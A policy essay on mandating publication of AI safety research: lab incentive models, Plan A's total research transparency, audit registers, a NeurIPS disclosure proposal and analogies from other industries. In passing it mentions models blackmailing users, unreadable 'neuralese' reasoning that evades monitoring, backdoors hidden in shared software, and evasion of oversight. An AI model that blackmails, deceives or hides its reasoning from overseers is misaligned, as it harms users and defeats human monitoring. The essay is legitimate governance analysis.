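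A promise to publish would be much weaker than a rule, because either lab could gain 4 by breaking its promise. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. In the same model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan studies the speed of research, but a publication accord without penalties would have the same weakness.

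Labs that expect to deal with each other for years are more likely to keep publishing without a law. If A withholds its work once, B can stop publishing for good. A then gets 7 once and nothing afterwards, whereas it would have got 3 in every round by continuing to publish. With these payoffs, B's threat is enough to keep A publishing if there is always at least a 57 per cent chance of another round.

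But B has to notice that A withheld something, and nobody outside a lab knows how many studies it has finished. The threat also fails if A thinks it is about to win outright. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that very rapid progress would make competition between AI companies more like a single round, which weakens their reasons to cooperate.

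### When the labs gain nothing by the exchange

The rule helps both labs only if each lab's loss from giving up its lead is between 2 and 9. If the loss is less than 2, the gain in reputation alone outweighs it, and no rule is necessary. If the loss is more than 9, it exceeds the combined gains from reputation and from reading the other lab's research, and the rule leaves both labs worse off.

In a purely relative race, a lab cares only about its position against its rival. Lab A loses whatever lab B gains from A's research, and reputation has no value. If each lab's research is worth 6 to the other, a lab that publishes alone gets −6 and its rival gets 6. If both publish, each gets 0, the same as if neither had. Equal labs then have no commercial reason to support or oppose the rule. A legislator could still want it, because the public would get the research without either lab falling behind.

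Real competition is probably somewhere in between. Gan assumes that half of the industry's eventual value goes to the winner of a race between three labs, and that all three share the other half equally. By Gan's formula, a lab six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44 per cent chance of winning. If publication wiped out that lead, its chance would fall to one in three and its expected earnings would fall by about 14 per cent, a serious loss but far from ruinous. The loss could be smaller if, as research cited by Askell and colleagues argues, companies often do better by entering a market late, when they can learn from a pioneer's spending and mistakes.

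Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Gan's calculations cover the period between AI that automates AI model engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the slower pace they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. These figures describe an invented scenario, and Gan warns that publishing safety findings has different effects. A rule confined to safety research would leave each lab's best capabilities work private, so most of the reason to race would remain.

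Equal labs can even both end up worse off. When the two labs that each spent $10 million on a study both published, each lab's profit fell from $5 million to $2 million. Customers gained, because they paid a total of $24 million extra for products with both improvements, instead of $30 million extra for products with one improvement each.

The labs' loss is a poor argument against the rule in this case. Askell and colleagues describe a price war as a collective-action problem among companies, but one that mostly benefits consumers. Competition law bars companies from solving it by fixing prices. Legislators still have to consider whether labs will keep paying for safety research if they earn less from it.

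### When one lab has done most of the research

If A has twice as much research as in the original example and B has half as much, publishing reduces A's lead by 12 and gives B research worth 14. B loses only 3 by publishing and gives A research worth 3.5. Each lab still gains 2 in reputation.

| | Reputation | Lost lead | Reading the other's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 2 | −12 | 3.5 | −6.5 |
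| Lab B | 2 | −3 | 14 | 13 |

Both labs have obeyed the same rule, but A is still much worse off than it was under secrecy. The competitive disadvantage objection still applies in this case, because giving both labs the same duty to publish does not ensure that each receives as much as it gives.

A much smaller gap is enough to hurt A. If A's research grows and B's shrinks in the same proportion, A begins to lose once it has about 1.6 times as much as B. In the Future of Life Institute's count of safety publications, Anthropic had about 1.6 times as many as OpenAI and five times as many as Meta. These ratios are only a rough guide, because some papers are worth far more than others and the counts leave out the unpublished work that a mandate would release.

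The leader's disadvantage is smaller in a large industry, because it has more rivals to learn from. If a third lab with an ordinary amount of research joined the exchange, A could read work worth another 7 and would finish at 0.5. This assumes that A would not lose more of its lead by having a second lab read its work, but it probably would.

### Compensating the leader

The two labs' results add up to 6.5, so B gains more than A loses. Any payment from B to A between 6.5 and 13 would leave both better off than under secrecy. A payment of 9.75, for example, would leave each with 3.25. B could also compensate A with something other than money, perhaps computing time. Askell and colleagues make the general point that when cooperation creates value overall but one side would lose by it, cooperation becomes more likely if the two can bargain over the surplus. In a purely relative race, though,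 there is no surplus because A's loss equals B's gain, and B would have to give up its whole gain to return A to where it started.

Private bargaining is also difficult because B can't judge what A's research is worth without seeing it, and has little reason to pay once it has. Lawyers may also advise against the deal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from working together on safety even when the law would allow it. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what coordination they would permit.

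A law could set the payment instead, as American pesticide law does when one company relies on another's test data. It could make each lab pay the other a fixed share of what it gains by reading the other's research. The share would have to be at least 62 per cent in this example, because A would also owe something to B. Somebody would then have to measure those gains, and B would have a strong incentive to claim that it hadn't used A's method or would soon have found it anyway. A fee for each use would also encourage B to save money by leaving a safety method out of its product, which would defeat the purpose of publication.

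A flat charge avoids that. Every frontier developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund could reward labs according to the value of what they published. B would then owe the same amount whether or not it used A's work, so the charge would not discourage B from using it. Somebody would still have to judge the value of the research, but an expert panel could do this without examining B's training methods.

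Askell and colleagues also mention agreements to share the economic gains from winning the AI race. If A were entitled to part of B's later earnings, A would lose less by falling behind, and nobody would have to put a price on each paper. Companies that each expect to win would find it hard to reach such an agreement.

Legislators may decide not to compensate A. The lab with the most research may also have the most money, and taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidizing it. But without compensation, A would probably oppose the rule and look for ways to publish less.

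### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, name five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Their paper is about whether companies take enough care in developing AI, but the conditions also apply to publication, and each has a counterpart in the example of the two equal labs.

| Condition | Meaning for publication | In the example |
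|---|---|---|
| High trust | A lab expects its rivals to publish work as useful as its own | The chance that the rival publishes |
| Shared upside | Labs gain a lot if all publish | 3 |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little if it publishes and its rivals do not | −4 |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little by staying silent while its rivals publish | 7 |
| Shared downside | Labs do badly if all stay silent | 0 |

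Trust alone can't solve the problem. Even if A is certain that B will publish, it gets 7 by staying silent and only 3 by publishing. Trust begins to matter when silence is less rewarding. Suppose a lab that stays silent while its rival publishes loses 5 through public criticism. It then gets 2 instead of 7, and A will publish if it thinks the chance of B publishing is more than 80 per cent. A legal duty with a serious penalty would both make silence less attractive and raise A's confidence in B. But A would also need to believe that B was publishing its important results and not just its trivial ones.

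The shared benefit comes largely from avoiding duplicated work. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that labs that keep their work private each need their own team for every line of research. Three labs that separately spend $10 million finding the same flaw could have found it once and spent the other $20 million on something else. When labs already know the same things, publication benefits them less, but it also reveals less to competitors. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a developer can disclose what its competitors already know with little or no harm to its competitive position. A legislator who wanted an easy start could begin with such material.

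A lab is most exposed when it publishes a valuable method and a rival publishes nothing. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives European rules on electronics as an example of low exposure. Manufacturers could not sell in the EU unless they stopped using lead solder, so those that complied had little to fear from one that did not. A government could similarly make publication a condition of selling AI models in its market. This would protect labs less completely, because a lab that refused, or that the rule did not reach, could still read everything the others published and use it elsewhere.

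Publication does worst on low advantage, the condition that a developer gains little by defecting while others cooperate. OpenAI's example of low advantage is the USB connector, where a manufacturer that departs from the standard ends up with a plug that doesn't fit most devices. A lab that withholds its safety research has no such problem, because its models work as well as before and it can still improve them by reading its rivals' papers. The temptation to withhold research is strongest when labs are nearly level, since a small gain can then change who leads. Only a penalty for withholding research, or a reward for publishing it, would offset this advantage.

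Askell and colleagues suggest that companies could increase openness gradually. If A and B each release a tenth of their research and then check whether the other did the same, a lab whose rival cheats loses 0.4 instead of 4. A law could phase in a publication duty in the same way, starting with results of little use to rivals. Labs could then build some trust before they had to publish valuable methods, although compliance with the easy early requirements would be weak evidence of how they would treat the harder ones.

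### A disaster at one lab would hurt the others

The last condition, shared downside, suggests that labs already have a reason to share safety research. A customer who gets bad code from one company's model can switch to another's, but a customer may give up on AI altogether if a model tries to blackmail them. A lab can therefore protect its own business by making its rivals' models safer.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators realised they were "hostages of each other". They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and collects good practice. Only members can buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. The institute has helped raise safety standards across the industry, backed by a government regulator that can revoke licences.

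The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI labs. American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories and took few customers from one another, so they lost little by sharing a safety method. They also acted only after an accident. Because they shared a reputation, they sometimes tried to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Labs that depend on each other's reputation may likewise share methods among themselves while hiding embarrassing findings from the public.

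In the two-lab example, suppose that each lab would lose 100 if a disaster happened at either one. If B's use of A's research makes a disaster 3 percentage points less likely, publishing reduces A's expected loss from disaster by 3, so its net loss from publishing falls from 4 to 1. A still wouldn't publish voluntarily, because the reduction would have to be more than 4 points. The argument from shared disaster is thus most persuasive for research that prevents catastrophes and does little to improve the product.

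Ding's model of safety warnings gives a similar result. If a lab's only reward for issuing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will issue one only when it expects the warning to reduce that risk, even after allowing for rivals who speed up in response. These voluntary warnings therefore make everyone safer, but they are rare. In Ding's numerical example, about 3 per cent of advanced labs with a dangerous finding would publish it for this reason alone, as would about 5 per cent of less advanced labs.

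Paying labs to report produces more warnings, but it also makes rivals more likely to speed up after each one. In Ding's example, a payment of about 1.7 units nearly doubles the reduction in accident risk, while a payment above 4.2 makes the warnings harmful on balance. Compensation for publishing news of a dangerous capability can therefore be too high, but the same limit does not necessarily apply to payment for a safety method that reveals little about how advanced a lab is.

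Labs also ignore much of the harm a disaster would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI often harms people who are neither the company nor its customers, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. A lab may therefore neglect a method that protects only third parties, even if it shares one that protects the industry's reputation.

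Some of the benefit of shared safety research may also be lost because labs respond to lower risk by moving faster. Gan estimates that if safety research became 25 per cent more productive for everyone and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But in Gan's model the racing labs raise the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent, which still preserves most of the benefit.

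### Who would pay for the research?

Free use by others could reduce how much safety research labs fund. With publication, each of the two labs earns only $6 million from its own $10 million study, so each does better by cancelling that study and using the other's. The collective-action problem then moves from publishing research to doing it. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that secrecy at least forces each lab to fund its own safety team, and warns that a legal duty to publish might lead labs to invest less or to relabel safety work as capabilities research. A patent would let the inventor publish a method and charge others for using it, but outsiders can seldom tell how a lab trained its models, and the charge would discourage rivals from adopting the method. A prize pays the inventor and leaves the method free, though somebody has to fund it and choose the winners. *Market Incentives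 for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly concludes that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public money, whereas audits and fines raise investment but cut profits. Labs could instead share the cost in advance. Felstead discusses pooled computing power and a joint industry fund for independent research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring labs to join a mutual insurer that would do research for all of them, although it would be unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI. Cost-sharing addresses the problem most directly. If A and B split the cost of every study, each pays $5 million for a study that earns it $6 million, so both studies become worthwhile again.

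## Could the rule reach every competitor and be enforced?

Labs A and B each gained 3 from a uniform rule because each could read the other's work. Suppose a third lab, C, competes with both but is outside the rule, so it reads their work without publishing its own. If A and B each lose a further 4 to C, their gains of 3 become losses of 1, and both would do better if nobody published. C gains up to 14 if each lab's work is worth 7 to it.

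A and B still benefit from the rule as long as each loses less than 3 to outsiders. A weak outsider therefore does little harm, but a strong one can leave everyone who obeys the rule worse off than they would be without it. The rule also gives companies near its boundary a good reason to stay outside it.

### Who would stay outside?

A start-up below the legal thresholds usually lacks the chips to exploit a rival's research, so exempting it does little harm to the companies that must publish. But some methods, such as the one behind InstructGPT, need few chips, and a small company could apply them to a model it had downloaded for free. Lower thresholds would cover such companies, but they would also burden many others that don't compete with the frontier labs.

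Foreign developers are a bigger problem. A government can make publication a condition of selling in its market, but this has little effect on a developer that sells nothing there. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. An American business can use such a model on its own machines without dealing with the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. A ban on models from developers that refuse to publish would therefore be hard to enforce.

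### Does American publication help China?

In the national form of the objection, the publishers are American labs and the outsiders are Chinese ones. The same committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That finding is mainly about distillation, which doesn't require research papers, but a rival close behind can make good use of papers too. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in June 2026 at agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out largely by itself. Its developer, Z.ai, had no technical safety publications in the Future of Life Institute's count, so it looks a lot like lab C.

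People who reject the national objection reply that Chinese labs publish a great deal themselves. This is true of models and training methods. DeepSeek, for example, published its reinforcement learning algorithm and releases copies of its models saved partway through training, which outside researchers can study.

Chinese companies publish much less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6 per cent), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had published results by launch day, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all. The companies may have run tests privately. The count also includes years when safety reports were rare everywhere, and the article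 gives no comparable figure for American companies.

Chinese universities are more productive. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that 20 of the 28 main research groups are at universities, and that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about a tenth of the papers.

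American labs can read what Chinese researchers publish without publishing anything themselves. Chinese openness therefore doesn't reduce the disadvantage that a new American duty to publish would create for American labs, unless Chinese researchers were likely to stop publishing in response to American secrecy.

A better reply is that safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. In the earlier example, each lab would lose 100 from a disaster at any lab. If C's use of the published research made a disaster one percentage point less likely, A and B would each avoid an expected loss of 1, cancelling the loss of 1 that the rule caused them. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that gain enough from a public good to supply it even if nobody else contributes, and the United States might be in that position. It did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic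 designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

The benefit depends on Chinese labs using what they read. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that these labs generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that the regulators care mostly about political content. Such labs might adopt only the methods that improve their products. But several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with too little computing power for testing. A lab without enough computing power would gain more than most from reading about tests that others had run.

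### Which topics can rivals share?

Some safety topics are much less useful to a rival than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks for rival states that work together on safety. Joint research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one side catch up with the other, expose sensitive information, or give one side a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Publication largely avoids the last risk, because the two sides build nothing together, but the other three remain.

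Bucknall and colleagues think two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and ways to verify what other parties do with AI. They are more cautious about tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since these may involve information that matters to national security. A legislator worried about China could therefore start by requiring publication of verification research, which would also help enforce any later agreement with China, though this would do little for people who want to see the labs' alarming test results.

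American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as American researchers' main foreign partner on AI safety papers. Still, most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *Plan A*, which would bring Chinese labs under the same rule as American ones. The two countries would jointly regulate frontier AI and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The plan depends on what the project calls "total research transparency". Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make nearly all frontier research public almost immediately, including algorithms, code and documentation.

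Model weights, much of the training data and some training settings would stay in secure data centres, where not even the companies' own researchers could view them. American and Chinese monitors would make sure each company logged its work. A public database would record everything researchers sent in or took out, and anyone could buy computing time in the data centres to run experiments. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it hard to steal a model, because a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days to transfer and the public could see the transfer happening.

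A company gains little by racing to find a better algorithm if all its rivals get it at once. The project's example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in a form that people can't read. Many researchers would like to avoid it because it makes models harder to monitor, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a competitor does so first. With total transparency, each could see that nobody else was trying. A reader who commented on *AI 2040*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, thought this argument was overstated because the first company to use a discovery still gets an advantage. In Gan's model, labs slow down when they share all their capability findings, which supports the project's argument, but the model assumes that no lab gets such a head start.

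The project compares its proposal with two more secretive ones, and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Proposal | What may leave the research data centres | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted auditors' reports, models for use by customers, and the researchers themselves | about 47% |
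| Algorithmic security | Models for use by customers only; researchers stay inside | about 14% |

The project's members call these figures very rough and say they aren't security experts. If the figures are roughly right, filtered transparency would keep only about 20 percentage points more of the progress secret than full publication would, because researchers can memorise an algorithm and take it home. The members accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret AI projects. Officials who can't show the evidence to outside experts have to rely on employees of the companies they regulate.

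Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, supports total research transparency because of her experience assessing labs without it. For a report on the risk that companies lose control of their models, METR had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk, and it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if everything were open, outsiders could find risks they hadn't known to ask about. It also argues that enforcement would be almost trivial, because researchers at competing companies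 would have the expertise and incentive to report violations.

Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies into "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP", and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead is the US advantage in computing power, which *Plan A* would probably shrink as well. She expects that the world will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

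The plan also has problems unrelated to corporate opposition. Two readers on the Alignment Forum pointed out that nobody could take the research back if openness proved to be a mistake, and that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. The project concedes that companies might avoid studies that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments about what to prohibit.

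An agreement like this is a long way off. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

### How a lab could evade the duty

A lab that wanted to keep the coding study to itself could avoid a publication rule in several ways. Because the corrected reward makes a better programming assistant, the lab could classify the project as product development, which a law about safety research would not cover. It could also publish two pages saying that a change in training made its models more honest about bugs, and omit the test, the settings and the figures. Or the researchers could discuss the result in a meeting, change the reward and never write a report.

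Labs already publish many reports with little detail. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. None adequately disclosed how far its models' training data overlapped with the tests used to judge them. A company may announce that outside testers found no dangerous capability without publishing the test procedure or explaining the threshold it used for calling a capability dangerous. If a law didn't specify which materials a report must contain, labs could comply by publishing reports like these.

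Relabelling is harder to prevent because the new label is often accurate, as it would be for the coding study. A law could cover any study that measures a listed behaviour, such as deception or evasion of oversight, whatever the company calls the study. Total research transparency would remove the problem, because capabilities research would be public too.

If a lab doesn't write up its results, its other teams can't learn from them, and the experiments still leave traces. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has promised to collect logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for problems. OpenAI monitors the full conversations of the coding agents it uses internally. Auditors with access to such records could find experiments the lab never wrote up.

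A register of studies would make the rule easier to enforce. The lab would enter each experiment, with its question and planned measurements, before running it, and would later publish the result or explain to the regulator why it had not. Rivals could learn a lot about the lab's plans from the register, so the regulator would have to keep recent entries confidential. The register would also have to exempt experiments below a certain size to keep the paperwork manageable, and an experiment on three small models like those in the coding study might be exempt.

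Suppose the register contains 100 experiments and an auditor examines 20 at random. If the lab has concealed one reportable result, the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and if the lab has concealed five, the chance of finding at least one is 68 per cent. This assumes the auditor recognises a concealed result on seeing it, which is more likely if auditors can look around freely than if they have to send questionnaires, as METR did.

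The penalties in existing law would be far too small to deter a lab in this position. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, so a 20 per cent chance of paying it costs the lab $0.6 million on average. Publishing a valuable paper cost $15 million in the starting case of the earlier estimate. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $75 million to make publication cheaper, unless the lab also feared the scandal. A fine set as a percentage of revenue could reach that level for the largest companies without bankrupting smaller ones.

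Auditors also can't inspect labs abroad unless the foreign government consents. Even if China passed an identical law, labs in each country would have to trust the other country's inspectors to enforce it. This is why *Plan A* puts monitors from both countries in the data centres.

### Could a conference do it instead?

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a route that needs neither a legislature nor a treaty. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, would set conditions for papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough to release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. Authors would have to list each such claim, describe exactly which version of the model they tested and in what setting, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

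- **Public:** the authors release the test questions, code and scoring rules, so that anyone can repeat the test.
- **Controlled:** if release would be risky, independent reviewers examine the materials in confidence and the public gets a summary.
- **Restricted:** if even confidential review is impossible, the authors may mention the result but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

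The conference would begin with five questions on its existing checklist for authors. In the second year it would test a confidential panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their level of disclosure, and the organisers could reject a paper whose authors had asked for confidential treatment in bad faith.

These conditions would reach several of the outsiders that a national law misses. A Chinese lab would face the same checklist as an American one, and so would a start-up with no revenue, because any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous capabilities would be covered, however little computation went into the model. The checklist would also address reports that give little evidence, since authors who withheld evidence would have to weaken their conclusions.

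The proposal does less to protect trade secrets. To support a claim that a training method made a model less toxic, for example, the authors would need to provide the training settings and the reward model, which are exactly what a competitor would want. The proposal allows confidential treatment for risks of misuse and risks to security, privacy or legal position, but not for competitive harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues would, however, let a single reviewer examine some proprietary test systems in confidence.

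A lab that disliked these terms could publish on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the prestige of peer review, and that regulators give more weight to peer-reviewed findings. This is convincing for researchers who care about their academic reputations, but less so for system cards, which companies publish themselves and which contain many of the claims that matter most to customers and governments. Anthropic also got wide coverage for its blackmail tests without waiting for a conference to accept them. And the checklist applies only to submitted papers, so a lab could leave the coding study unpublished without breaking the conference's rules.

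## What happened in other industries when competitors could see the data?

No government appears to have required AI labs to publish their safety research, so nobody can observe how a requirement would affect competition between them. But companies in other industries have let competitors see crash records, failed trials and toxicity tests, often because the law required it. The evidence leaves little doubt that competitors learn from what they read. How much disclosure hurts a company seems to depend on what else protects its product, and AI labs have less protection than most of these companies.

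### Self-driving cars

Like AI labs, companies that build self-driving cars train models and compete to be first, and their failures can hurt people who never bought the product. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked in *My Precious Crash Data* why these companies share so few records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what regulators require. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people who worked with such data, half in the traditional car industry and half in specialised firms. Three of the twelve had academic affiliations.

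All of them thought sharing would be useful. One called it "crazy" that so many autonomous cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. But they worried that outsiders would learn from a dataset which situations a company considers dangerous, how it designs its sensors and models, and where its cars still fail. One engineer's team, for example, had learned to search its recordings for a person lying on the ground, which can mean that a car has hit a cyclist. A competitor that saw this label in the data would learn the technique without having to develop it. Another interviewee said that much of his company's data came from prototypes it had never released. They didn't see privacy as the main obstacle, since most of their companies already blurred faces.

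A research lead at one firm called the data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution is also the first to sell it. Another interviewee's employer had stopped outsourcing its data labelling and built an American team of 600 to 700 people to do it.

These people clearly believe the competitive disadvantage objection, but the study can't show whether they are right. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and relied almost entirely on what they said about their own work, and none of them described a case of a rival gaining from shared crash data. Some of their answers suggest they may have overestimated the danger. Many thought their own company was ahead in some kind of data work but admitted that no company was ahead in every kind. If each company leads in something different, each also has something to learn, and an exchange could leave them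 all better off, like the two equal labs under a uniform rule.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose that policymakers sort this knowledge into tiers. Companies would have to share what is essential to safety but could keep design insights private. A company might recreate a dangerous scene, such as a cyclist falling in heavy rain, in a shared simulator. Other companies could then test their own software on the scene without seeing the original recordings or the model that had handled it. But many interviewees said that identifying a dangerous situation often took more time and money than solving it. The scene may therefore be the most valuable thing the company has, and it would fall in the tier that everyone must share.

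An AI lab could split its research in a similar way. In the coding study, it could publish the test with the planted bugs and withhold the corrected reward, so rivals would still have to work out a remedy. The lab would probably lose less of its competitive advantage than a car company that published its dangerous scenes. Safety is a large part of what self-driving car companies sell, because nobody will buy a car that keeps crashing, whereas people buy a chatbot mainly for what it can do. But an AI lab can use a rival's test sooner. A car company may have to adapt a scene to different sensors, while a lab could test its own model on the planted bugs the same afternoon.

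### When rivals build on a company's science

Economists have tried to measure the loss that the car engineers feared. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) tracked who used companies' published scientific papers by looking at patents, which often cite the papers they draw on. They counted a citation to a company's paper as internal use if it appeared in the company's own patent and as a spillover if it appeared in a competitor's, giving spillovers more weight the more the two companies' markets overlapped.

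The 2020 draft of the paper covers 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. Arora and colleagues found that a company later published about 0.7 per cent fewer papers when citations from rivals rose by 10 per cent, and about 0.7 per cent more when citations from its own patents rose by the same amount. Investors seemed to make the same distinction, since a company's market value was lower when rivals used its science and higher when it used the science itself.

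A promising field attracts more papers and more patents from everybody, which can hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the economists used research tax credits, which vary between American states and change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the science. The estimated fall in papers then roughly doubled, to 1.4 per cent. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that spillovers caused the fall, but the pattern is what we would expect if the objection were right.

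Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from discoveries at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center that Xerox failed to turn into products, and people often blame this for the laboratory's decline. But the laboratory also gave Xerox the laser printer, which helped the company recoup its investment.

Another result in the draft is more encouraging for supporters of a uniform rule. A company was worth more when its competitors had published more papers, and less when they had taken out more patents. When the analysis included those papers and patents, the loss from competitors using the company's own science fell to a little over half its earlier size and was no longer statistically significant. This pattern resembles the payoffs in the example of labs A and B.

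The evidence applies only partly to AI. These manufacturers could stop publishing whenever they liked, so a company that published fewer papers may have done less research or may have kept its results private. The economists used papers to measure research, so they could not easily tell the difference. Under a duty to publish, a lab could not keep its results private and would have to cut the research or disguise it to protect itself. The manufacturers could also patent the products they developed from their science. AI labs mostly cannot patent a training method, and a well-equipped rival might copy something as simple as a corrected reward within weeks. The loss from each useful paper is therefore probably larger in AI than in manufacturing.

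### Failed drug trials

Drug companies publicly announce when they abandon a treatment, so their competitors can learn from their failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing one drug with one disease. All had reached phase II, which is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compared how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose rivals had not just failed.

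| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

On average, companies dropped about 1.2 per cent of projects each quarter, and the failure of a very similar drug would raise this to about 2.5 per cent. A failure also removes a competitor, which ought to encourage other companies to continue. But when the failed drug used the same mechanism as theirs, the warning that their own drug might fail had a stronger effect than the reduced competition.

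In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug, citing Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers halted three trials of another such drug, which it had acquired in a deal worth $1.25 billion.

Companies often learn little from the first announcement that a competitor's drug has failed. The detailed results may appear years later or not at all, but Krieger found that competitors reacted anyway. Removing the details from AI labs' papers might therefore not protect the labs, because the bare fact that something failed can be valuable. Krieger estimates that without such news, companies would have abandoned 129 fewer projects, about 5 per cent of the total, and would have kept others going for longer. The news led them to redirect more than $2 billion of research spending. Some of those decisions may have been mistakes,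 since a drug can work even though a similar one has failed.

So rivals save money by reading about failures, as they would in the coding study if the lab published the four remedies that didn't work. Krieger did not measure whether the company that announced the failure lost anything. It may have lost very little, because it had just given up on that drug for that disease, and a competitor that gives up too takes no sales from it. An AI lab that reports a failed remedy is usually still working on the problem against the same rivals, so publishing it would help them catch up.

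Drug companies also have little reason to wait for each other's results. Patents protect their drugs for a limited time and trials take years, so a company that waits has less time to sell its drug without competition. An AI lab could wait a month for a rival to finish an experiment and lose much less, so free-riding is a bigger danger in AI.

But sharing failures can also encourage research. Krieger's results suggest that companies are more willing to pursue a risky drug when many others are working on the same mechanism, because they expect news of the others' results to help them decide when to stop. AI labs that could rely on reading about each other's failures might likewise attempt safety research that now looks too uncertain to fund. However, companies may also crowd into the same few approaches and neglect the rest.

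### Earlier publication of patents

The closest thing to an experiment with a uniform publication rule is a change in American patent law. Until 2000, the patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing, for applications filed from 29 November 2000. Before Congress passed it, 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that the rule would harm inventors and stifle the flow of inventions. Supporters in Congress argued that secrecy was already hurting American researchers, who couldn't see what their foreign competitors were working on and wasted money repeating it.

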